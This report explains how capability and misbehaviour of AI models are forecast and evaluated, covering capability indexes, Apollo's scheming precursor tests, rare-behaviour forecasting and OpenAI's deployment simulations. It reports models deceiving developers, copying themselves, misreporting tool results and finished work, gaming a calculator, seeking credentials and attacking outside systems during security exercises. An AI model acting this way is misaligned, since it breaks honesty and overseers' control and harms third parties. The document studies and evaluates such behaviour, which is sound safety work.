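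The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For Anthropic's version of the index, Mowshowitz gives the rule of thumb that a rise of five points roughly doubles a model's chance of success at a given task. In the equation, the odds double, so the rule is approximately right only when the chance is low. A model with a 10% chance of success would rise to 18%, and one with a 50% chance would rise to 67%.

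### The frontier trend

In its analysis of data from September 1, 2026, Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the models that had the highest ECI score when they came out. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The rate for non-reasoning models was 6 points a year. If Mowshowitz's rule also holds for the public index, a 14-point gain multiplies the odds of success by about seven, so a year of progress would raise a 10% chance of success to about 44%.

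Epoch AI also forecasts the next frontier model's score. It refits the trend on 500 resampled versions of the data, adds the usual scatter of models around the line, and reports the range that should contain the next score 90% of the time.

| Date of release | Score on the trend line | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| September 3, 2026 | 165.3 | 162.0 to 170.8 |
| November 5, 2026 | 167.7 | 164.2 to 173.7 |
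| December 31, 2026 | 169.9 | 166.2 to 176.3 |

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and Epoch AI later put its score at 167, within the forecast range. This was a fair test because the fit used no data from that model. But the range was almost nine points wide, and one success is only modest evidence that the method works.

A forecast based on the trend in earlier models would have underestimated reasoning models. o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, just inside the range that Epoch AI calculates from non-reasoning models. o1 scored 142.7 that December, when the top of the range was about 139. The break therefore took three months to show clearly in the index, and Epoch AI calculated the range later, with hindsight. Extending the old trend to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month.

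The index is too imprecise for fine comparisons. The 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, and an error of three points equals more than two months of progress at the current rate. The trend also describes only the best model from any company. Grok 4.6, which xAI released in August 2026, scored 156.2, about eight points below the trend line. A developer needs a trend through its own earlier models to forecast its next one.

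### Anthropic's test for a bend in the trend

Anthropic introduced such a trend in its card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its version of the index, AECI, uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and benchmarks link the internal and public data, so Anthropic warns against comparing its scores directly with the public ones.

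Anthropic wanted to know whether its progress had sped up, and tested this in four steps:

1. It took each model's highest-scoring configuration and dropped any model that did not advance the frontier.
2. It chose an earlier model as the breakpoint and fitted one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it.
3. It divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 would mean no change, and a ratio of 2 would mean that scores were rising twice as fast.
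4. It repeated this with each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint.

The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. The range is wide because very few models come after a recent breakpoint, so a single high score can greatly change the slope of the later line.

Anthropic tested whether the ratio held up when it removed groups of benchmarks and models. It also refitted the whole index as of each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it is released. Its biggest remaining doubt was about the choice of benchmarks, because most were too easy for Mythos Preview and few were hard enough to measure its score precisely.

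Anthropic concluded that its trend had bent upward, but said it did not know whether later models would stay on the steeper line. It also argued that the bend was not a sign of AI speeding up its research. The people who made the main advances told the company they had done so without much help from AI, although Anthropic considered the details too sensitive to publish. It added that any acceleration in Mythos Preview's score would have come from the models that helped build it, and that Mythos Preview's own effect on research would show up only in its successors' scores. A slope test can detect that a developer's progress has sped up, but not why, and it gives little advance warning.

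Some outsiders read the result more dramatically. The essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* explores what would happen if Mythos Preview marked the start of a period in which AI's time horizon (the length of task a model can complete) doubled every month. It assumes for this exercise that the model was not an outlier.

The public index gives little support for such a rapid acceleration. Fable 5, which Anthropic released two months later, scored 162.5, almost exactly on Epoch AI's trend line of 162.0. Anthropic had previously been behind the frontier, with Claude Opus 4.5 about four points below the line in November 2025. Between those two releases, Anthropic's best public score rose by about 23 points a year, compared with 14 for the frontier. Some of the bend in Anthropic's trend may therefore have come from catching up with competitors. A developer that looks only at its own models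 can't distinguish catching up from faster progress across the field.

### From Opus 5 to Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2

In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1 on Anthropic's index, slightly above Fable 5 at 161. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* describes the model as the first Opus on the steeper trend that began with Mythos Preview. On the public index, Fable 5 scored higher, at 162.5 to Opus 5's 161.6. These differences are far smaller than the margins of error, and both indexes support the view in Anthropic's card that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5.

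Models with similar overall scores can have important differences in dangerous abilities. Anthropic chose not to train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, Opus 5 found security holes about as well as Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, but turned far fewer of them into working attacks. Mowshowitz suspects that model size also contributed. A forecast of the overall index would not have shown this difference, which matters more for safety than a point or two on the index.

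In the Mythos 5.2 card, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic states that a change of slope now fits the scores better than the "one-time jump" it had previously reported. The two descriptions lead to different forecasts. Suppose a developer's scores normally rise 12 points a year, and it then releases a model that scores above the trend. If this was a one-time jump, its scores should rise another 12 points over the next year. If the pace has instead risen to 1.88 times the old rate, which is Anthropic's central estimate, they should rise about 23. By the five-point rule, those 11 extra points would multiply the odds of success by more than four.

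According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic refitted this estimate 100 times, and 32 of the results were 2 or higher. In the April test, each refit used a random 80% of the benchmarks. If Anthropic did the same here, the spread of results reflects the choice of benchmarks but not the choice of breakpoint, which alone moved the April ratio from 1.86 to 4.3. The true uncertainty would then be larger than the published interval.

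AECI scores from different documents may also not be comparable. Kaplan's figures from December put Opus 5.5 at 177.4, about 15 points above the July score for Opus 5, though Anthropic released the two models only two months apart. That gain would be a year's progress on Epoch AI's trend, and it is far more than a pace of 1.88 times would produce in two months. Anthropic probably refitted the index between July and December, which can shift every score, so a fair comparison needs both models' scores from the same fit.

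OpenAI now has its own version, which Mowshowitz lists as the OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index (OECI) in his review of the GPT-6.2 card. It comes directly after the card's assessment of AI self-improvement. Scores on different companies' indexes aren't interchangeable, for the same reason that AECI and ECI scores aren't.

These indexes would be much more useful as forecasts if developers stated an expected score before testing. Anthropic's account of its index in the Mythos Preview card gives no such score, and Mowshowitz's accounts of the results for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.2 don't mention one. Readers can see that a model is above an earlier trend, but not whether its developer expected that. Anthropic already refits its index at past release dates, so it could fairly easily publish an expected range for the next model before testing begins, as Epoch AI in effect does for the frontier.

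### From a release date to a benchmark score

An overall index doesn't directly predict performance on particular tasks, such as how often a model will fix a software bug. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of predicting benchmark scores and used one of them to forecast the performance of AI agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. Developers no longer disclose the training compute of most frontier models, so the final forecasts use only a model's release date, as a proxy for improvements in training methods and growth in compute.

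The forecast has two steps:

1. A straight line predicts the frontier's general ability on a given date: z = c·date + d.
2. An S-shaped curve converts that ability into a benchmark score: score = σ(e·z + f).

The constants c, d, e and f come from past models. The line uses only models that were at the frontier. The curve uses all available models, which assumes that ability relates to benchmark scores in the same way for weak and strong models.

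For general ability, z, the researchers used the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the one they prefer. As in chess, a model's rating rises when it wins. Suppose the best rating starts at 1,300 and rises by 100 points a year, and a benchmark's curve predicts a score of 50% at 1,300, 73% at 1,400 and 88% at 1,500. The score would rise by 23 percentage points in the first year and 15 in the second, even though ability rose at a steady rate. This invented example shows why extending a straight line through benchmark scores would give inaccurate forecasts.

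The researchers also tried a measure called PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. To compare the methods, they sorted 38 models by release date and divided them into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted scores for the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. For frontier models, the table gives the root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical miss that counts large misses more heavily.

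| Route to the benchmark score | Error starting from compute | Error starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through Elo | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

Pimpale and colleagues chose to forecast from release date via Elo, although PC-1 was slightly more accurate, because almost every public frontier model has an Elo rating. A forecast for the following year would probably have larger errors than the backtest did, because some backtest periods were only two months long and there were few frontier models to test.

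Elicitation made an even larger difference. The researchers built a simple scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop) and tested 17 models with it. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% with this scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. The researchers therefore made a low-elicitation forecast from their own tests and a high-elicitation forecast that added the best published results.

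| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast for January 2026 | High-elicitation forecast for January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity exercises) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (research engineering, where 1 is the expert baseline) | 0.73 | none |

They also forecast when models would reach certain scores. Their best guess for 90% on SWE-bench Verified with high elicitation was March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Their best guess for expert-level performance on RE-Bench was December 2026, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so almost any outcome would have been consistent with the forecast.

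### How the forecasts turned out

The low-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified was probably too low. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems (27.6% of the benchmark) that frontier models often failed to solve. This implies that the models usually solved most of the remaining 72%, well above the forecast of 54%. The comparison isn't exact, because scoring the forecast properly would require running newer models in the same simple scaffold. Lists of published scores don't solve this problem. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), for example, follows the benchmark from October 2024 to July 2026 but gives scores as each source originally reported them.

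The high-elicitation forecast of 87% is difficult to judge because the benchmark was later found to be flawed. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of the problems it audited, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly but failed these tests would score about 84%. Pimpale and colleagues had assumed that scores could rise to 100%, so their forecast may have been higher than a model could reach by solving the problems properly. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which can raise scores. A forecast could therefore be right about the score but wrong about the model's ability, or the reverse.

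Some indirect evidence suggests that the RE-Bench forecast was too slow. In one of Anthropic's own research tasks, a model has to speed up the training of a language model, and Anthropic treats a fourfold speedup as equivalent to four to eight hours of human work. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, averaged a speedup of more than 16 times. The task differs from those in RE-Bench, but the result suggests that models were already competitive with experts on some work of this kind a year before the forecast date.

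The most likely cause of such errors is that progress sped up after the shift to reasoning models. Pimpale and colleagues fitted almost all their predictions to earlier models and warned that progress might now be faster. Epoch AI's figures support this warning, as the ECI frontier has risen more than twice as fast since the shift as before it.

Evidence from one large panel suggests that human experts may not have adjusted enough for this shift. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, reviewed its panel's predictions in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026). It concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Not every expert was necessarily wrong, since some expected faster progress than the median, but a developer that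 relied on the median forecast would probably have prepared too late.

### Precursor tests and Apollo's check of them

All these methods need models that already have some measurable success. For a dangerous ability that no model has shown yet, developers can use a precursor test, which measures a simpler ability that they think must come first. If a model fails, developers infer that it lacks the dangerous ability. If it passes, they test for the dangerous ability more closely or prepare safeguards. The worst error is a miss, in which a model fails the precursor test but has the dangerous ability.

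Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) is a rare attempt to check whether this kind of forecasting works. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had designed two sets of precursor tests in May 2024 to give early warning of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal that conflicts with what its developers or users want. OpenAI used the results in its system card for GPT-4o. In December 2024 Apollo published tests of scheming itself, which allowed a comparison with the precursor tests.

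One set of precursor tests measured whether a model could reason about itself. In one task, the model must write an email containing a particular word, but a filter scrambles that word in its output. The model has to notice the filter and remove the word from the blocklist. The other set measured whether a model could track what someone else knows. In one of these tasks, the model orders supplies for a gender-reveal party and must delete emails that would spoil the surprise for the user.

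The scheming tests gave a model a goal and let it discover that its developers or users wanted something else. Apollo recorded whether the model used deception or subversion, for example by trying to copy itself to another computer. Each test had easy, medium and hard versions, with fewer hints as the difficulty increased. Apollo ran each test 100 times on each of 22 models.

The precursor tests predicted the scheming results poorly. Apollo looked for pairs of thresholds such that no model below the precursor threshold would exceed the scheming threshold. It tried a 10-by-10 grid of thresholds at each difficulty level. Some pairs produced few misses, but often only because the scheming threshold was so high that hardly any model could reach it. Many of the pairs that would have been useful in practice missed models that scored low on the precursor tests but exceeded the scheming threshold.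 A straight-line prediction of scheming scores from precursor scores also did badly.

The easy versions predicted somewhat better than the medium and hard ones. Apollo thinks the hard precursor tests often depended on one unusual insight. On the filter task, for example, even a very capable model might score zero because, without a hint, it never checked whether something was altering its output. These tests were therefore sometimes harder than the scheming tests they were supposed to precede, and in those cases they could not give an early warning.

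Another problem is that precursor scores track general ability more closely than scheming scores do. Across the models, precursor scores had a correlation of 0.816 with an overall intelligence index, while scheming scores had a correlation of 0.412, which was not statistically significant. Squaring these correlations shows that general ability can account for about two thirds of the variation in precursor scores and one sixth of the variation in scheming scores. Scheming scores also depend on whether a model is inclined to scheme, which a test of skill can't measure.

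A behaviour that depends on inclination can become rarer as models improve. In Anthropic's weakened sandbox, the use of outside credentials or files fell from 39% of scenarios for Mythos 5 to 21% for Mythos 5.1, according to Help Net Security, and then to 3.1% for the more capable Mythos 5.2. A forecast based on the trend in ability would not have predicted this fall, though it could be partly because the newest model was more suspicious that it was being tested.

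Apollo Research presents its analysis as a research note, less rigorous than a published paper. The analysis covers one small group of tests, and better precursor tests might be more reliable. But Apollo could see both sets of results and look for the thresholds that worked best, which a real forecaster could not do. Apollo considers the reliability it found clearly insufficient for safety frameworks and recommends testing directly for the dangerous ability wherever possible.

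## Forecasting how often rare behaviour will appear after release

A direct test for a dangerous behaviour will usually miss it if it is rare enough. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while released models process billions a day. A failure that happens once in a million answers would probably not appear in the test, but it would happen about a thousand times in every billion answers after release.

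### What a test with no failures rules out

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent trials and sees no failures. The true failure rate could be zero, but it could also be low enough that the developer was lucky. Statisticians usually look for the rate at which such luck would have only a 5% chance. If p is the failure rate and n is the number of trials, then:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

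According to the rule of three, if a model doesn't fail in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 is the negative natural logarithm of 0.05, rounded. For 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1 in 1,000. A model with that failure rate would fail about 100,000 times in 100 million uses. To lower the bound to 1 in 100 million, the developer would need about 300 million trials without a failure.

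The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that the test prompts resemble the ones people will send. If a developer tests 3,000 slight rewordings of the same request, it learns much less than the rule suggests. If it chooses difficult prompts, finding no failures is stronger evidence that failures will be rare in ordinary use, but any failure rate it finds will be too high to use as a forecast.

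### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, estimate the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 999 times and comply on the next attempt. The elicitation probability therefore gives a developer more information than a single sampled answer, which shows whether the prompt passed or failed but not how close it came to failing.

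A few prompts usually account for much of the risk, so the forecast concerns the highest probabilities. The researchers assume that these follow a curve:

−ln Q(n) = K·n^(−k)

Only one prompt in n has an elicitation probability above Q(n), and K and k are positive constants. The formula has the same shape as the one OpenAI used to predict GPT-4's programming results, with the number of prompts in place of compute. The researchers fit it to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. They expect this shape because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

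In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and the riskiest of 1,000 prompts has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The left side of the formula falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of about 0.6%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 2%.

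With this curve a developer can forecast several things:

- **Worst-query risk:** the highest elicitation probability among all the prompts.
- **Behaviour frequency:** the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is above a chosen level, such as 50%.
- **Aggregate risk:** the chance of at least one failure if the model answers every prompt once.

Aggregate risk can be high even when no single prompt is very risky. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

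To test the method, the researchers had a Claude model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000. In most experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could calculate directly without sampling thousands of answers.

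The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts' scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they falsely reassure the developer.

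In a smaller experiment that was closer to real misuse, the researchers sampled many answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by 17 percentage points on average. In three quarters of cases, they correctly predicted whether the risk would exceed 50%.

The researchers also tested the new method on misaligned actions, such as avoiding shutdown, by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under many different system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives a model). The average error for single questions was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Developers most need a forecast when no prompt in the test set has made the model more than 50% likely to choose the misaligned action, and in those cases the error rose to 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler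 method.

These are useful results for a first attempt, but the forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test set. A developer that tests 1,000 prompts and expects a billion would need to forecast for a million times as many. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend that far, though they didn't check, and in one application it overestimated risk by more as the forecasts reached further. They also drew the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts from the same source, so they didn't test whether the forecasts stay accurate when users start asking for different things.

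### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI deals with part of that problem by using prompts from real users. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as a complement to targeted tests and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It works as follows:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, removes identifying details, and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
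2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a grading model labels the kinds OpenAI already tracks.
4. The share of replies with a given label becomes the forecast for that behaviour.
5. After release, OpenAI runs the same grading on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this on four GPT-5-series models, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models.

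In the main test, the researchers used conversations with GPT-5.2 to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 behaviours. They registered their first forecasts before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, 2026, more than a month after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The revised forecasts therefore came too late for OpenAI to use in deciding whether to release the model.

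The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have finished work it had not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
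| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method correctly predicted that false statements about tools would become about three times as common. Its largest error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Five of the 20 forecasts were off by more than a factor of two, all of them too low.

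Overall, the forecasts did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. They were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and the researchers' preregistered statistical test showed no advantage. The method did better on behaviours whose rates had changed more. It beat the no-change assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine.

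Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates (on a logarithmic scale) across three releases. But a forecast of no change would probably correlate strongly too, because some behaviours are consistently more than a hundred times as common as others.

A better argument for the method is that it usually predicts whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Across the three releases, the rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while OpenAI's older approach, which uses difficult prompts that made earlier models fail, predicted seven. A developer could reasonably use the simulation to decide which problems to work on before release, even if it could not trust the exact rates.

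To find the source of the errors, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. Since these contained the messages users had actually sent, most of any large remaining gap had to come from the simulation. The simulation did cause the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a technical difference in how they generated the replies, which OpenAI has since fixed.

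Less evidence supports the audit for new behaviours. Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, was the only significant new misbehaviour the researchers knew of in ChatGPT during this period. They found that an audit of a simulation would have caught it before release, but this was only one behaviour, and it was fairly common and already known to them. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. The researchers calculated that this ruled out new behaviours more common than about 1 in 35,000, assuming that the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times. A behaviour just below that limit could still occur about 2,900 times in 100 million replies.

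Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. The researchers repeated their simulations with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. That is surprisingly accurate given that the conversations were years old, though nobody has shown that the method works as well for other companies' models.

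### The forecast for GPT-6 Astra

A coding agent is harder to simulate than a chatbot because it reads files, runs programs and changes things outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model do this on real systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. OpenAI therefore uses another language model to generate plausible tool responses. This simulator has access to the original conversation and can run code in a copy of the original files.

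Williams and colleagues tested the simulator's realism by showing a judge model one real and one simulated continuation and asking which was real. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would pick the simulated continuation 50% of the time. The judge picked it in 11.6% of cases when the simulator had no extra information, and in 49.5% when the simulator had the original conversation, the files, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

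OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to 54,218 past coding tasks from the company's staff. For each task, OpenAI had both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, produce the final turn, and a monitoring model rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions, such as deleting stored data without asking, that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

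Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), compared with 73 (0.135%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a 53% reduction, but the counts are small. If the flags are independent, the 95% range for the reduction is roughly 30% to 69%, so Astra very likely did better, but how much better is uncertain. Flags at levels 1 and 2 also fell, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%. However, Astra searched for credentials more often than its predecessor.

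Neither model received a level 4 flag. By the rule of three, finding none in 54,218 tasks is still consistent with a rate as high as about 1 in 18,000, even if the monitoring model never misses a case.

OpenAI also checked whether Astra did better only because it suspected a test. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned being tested, the reduction was 57%. This suggests that Astra's improvement wasn't only due to suspecting a test, although a model can suspect one without writing it down.

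On September 22 OpenAI added a similar forecast for GPT-6 Sol, a less capable model in the same family. GPT-6 Sol received 42 serious flags in 50,319 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 66. The same rough calculation gives a reduction of between 6% and 57%.

OpenAI doesn't compare either forecast with rates from later use. The closest thing to such a check for coding agents is in the GPT-5.6 card, where OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of staff use showed an increase close in size to the forecast. This supports the method, but the test is weak because OpenAI gives no numbers for the match in its text, and some of the tasks in the simulation came from staff use of a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol itself.

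According to the same card, OpenAI could not fairly compare its published forecasts for GPT-5.5's behaviour in ChatGPT with the real rates, because it had since changed the simulation too much. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicted about 30% fewer cases of the model misrepresenting its work and 10% fewer of it concealing uncertainty. It counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 10% of the time, and did not correct for testing many behaviours at once. If it tested 20 behaviours and none had really changed, about two would still appear to have changed significantly.

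### Where forecasts from past use fail

A simulation based on old conversations can only show how a new model behaves in old situations, but people give a more capable model harder and longer tasks and access to more of their accounts. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a large change in what models can do. OpenAI similarly warns that the Astra forecast is mainly informative about internal use, because the public uses the model differently.

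A model can misbehave far more often in some situations than its average rate suggests. GPT-5.6 Sol drew serious flags in about 0.1% of staff coding tasks. OpenAI then gave it extremely hard security exercises in which it could cheat by attacking a system outside the exercise. Without the usual safeguards, it mounted a substantial attack 55.4% of the time. OpenAI built this test after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 while working on similar exercises. A random sample of ordinary coding tasks would contain few such situations, if any.

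Astra made no such attacks in OpenAI's test, but it did in a similar test by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. UK AISI put Astra in simulated security exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside open-source projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. This small change in wording reduced the rate by a factor of about 30, so a forecast based on tests with one set of instructions may be badly wrong for another.

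Changes to safeguards cause the same difficulty. In OpenAI's tests of realistic office work, GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended harm in 18.8% of tasks, but in 8.0% when it had a policy telling it when to ask for the user's approval. If a developer adds or removes such a policy after making its forecast, it needs to run the simulation again. Rates also change after release. For the typical behaviour in the ChatGPT study, the rate varied more over the life of one model than between successive models, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the system prompt and other settings.

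Attackers break the assumption that future prompts are a random sample. If an attacker finds a prompt that works 1% of the time, sending it 300 times gives a 95% chance of at least one success, and the attacker can share the prompt with others. Jones and colleagues' method can estimate what a fixed number of attempts from a known source would achieve, but an attacker who learns from each refusal changes the prompts, so they no longer come from that source. Forecasts of ordinary use therefore can't replace tests in which skilled people try to defeat the safeguards.

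Even when nothing else changes, a simulation can miss very rare failures. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest including more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting for this when calculating the overall rate. For example, if risky conversations make up 1 in 1,000 of real traffic, a developer could simulate only those and divide the failure rate it finds by 1,000 to get their contribution to the overall rate. This would make testing far more efficient, but the developer has to know in advance which conversations are risky.

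## How pre-release tests become a decision about capability

Nobody can directly test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because a realistic test would involve building one. Developers instead test something safer and judge what the result implies about the real danger. They usually start from a threat scenario and choose a proxy task that resembles it. Then they try to bring out the model's best performance (elicitation), score the results, compare them with human performance, ask experts to interpret them, and decide whether the model has the dangerous capability. Each step depends on an assumption, and one wrong assumption can make the decision wrong even if every measurement is accurate.

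### Anthropic's CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.2

The threshold defines the threat scenario behind Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos 5.2. As Anthropic explains in its card for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, CB-1 concerns help for someone with a basic technical background. A model reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the rare experts that a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon. This assumes that a shortage of experts is the main obstacle. If teams also lack time, a model that saves them time could be dangerous without replacing any experts.

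The wording of a threshold affects whether a model is judged to have crossed it. Anthropic used to describe CB-2 in terms of help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Under version 3.3 of its policy, a model must be able to functionally substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet, because a model could save an expert team weeks of work without replacing its best specialist. In its June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but still judged it to be below CB-2, calling this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

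For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's proxy tasks included one scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and one about rare earths, a group of metals. Teams that included subject experts worked with the model and submitted reports. Using these tasks as proxies assumes that a model would perform similarly in work on a weapon. Its performance might differ if, for instance, the hardest part of making a weapon has no counterpart in the harmless task.

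Using experts helped Anthropic elicit the model's abilities, because they know what to ask and can spot a bad answer. But the teams had only 16 hours, while a real weapons programme could spend months. They also reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributes partly to the product and its tools, and not necessarily to the model. A determined group could fix such problems, so the results may underestimate what that group could achieve.

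Graders then gave the highest overall score to a team of phage experts, but even that team's report got no more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The reliability of these scores depends on how well graders can recognise a workable plan on paper, which is especially difficult if the plan is new.

For the human baseline, graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days without the model. At eight hours a day, that is 120 hours, or 7.5 times the 16 hours the teams had. Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario thought they could not have finished in that time without the model.

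Both comparisons rely on people imagining how the work would have gone without AI. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with the tools than without them. Today's models are much better, so that result may no longer hold, but it shows that people can be wrong about even the direction of the effect. A second group of teams doing the same tasks without the model would give much stronger evidence.

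The experts' assessment explains how the model could save so much time and still produce infeasible plans. Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 highly capable at supporting literature review and computational analysis. But it cited papers that were only superficially relevant, overestimated the originality of small variations on existing work, and misjudged which technical details mattered. Specialists are valuable largely because they get these things right, so Anthropic reasonably gave more weight to the low feasibility scores than to the time saved. The argument is weaker for a team that already has good judgement and mainly needs faster analysis.

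Anthropic concluded from this evidence that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but it hadn't named a score that would have led to the opposite decision. Mowshowitz raised this objection, and he isn't convinced that the method would detect in advance a later model that crossed the CB-2 threshold. He makes the same objection to Anthropic's conclusion that the model can't yet carry out complete cyber operations on its own.

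Anthropic could have answered the objection by announcing a simple rule, such as treating a model as having reached CB-2 if two teams scored at least 6 out of 10 for feasibility. Readers could then see that a highest score of 3 was well below the required 6, and they could argue about whether 6 was the right number. A fixed rule would also have drawbacks, since an easy proxy task could trigger it and a badly designed one might never trigger it.

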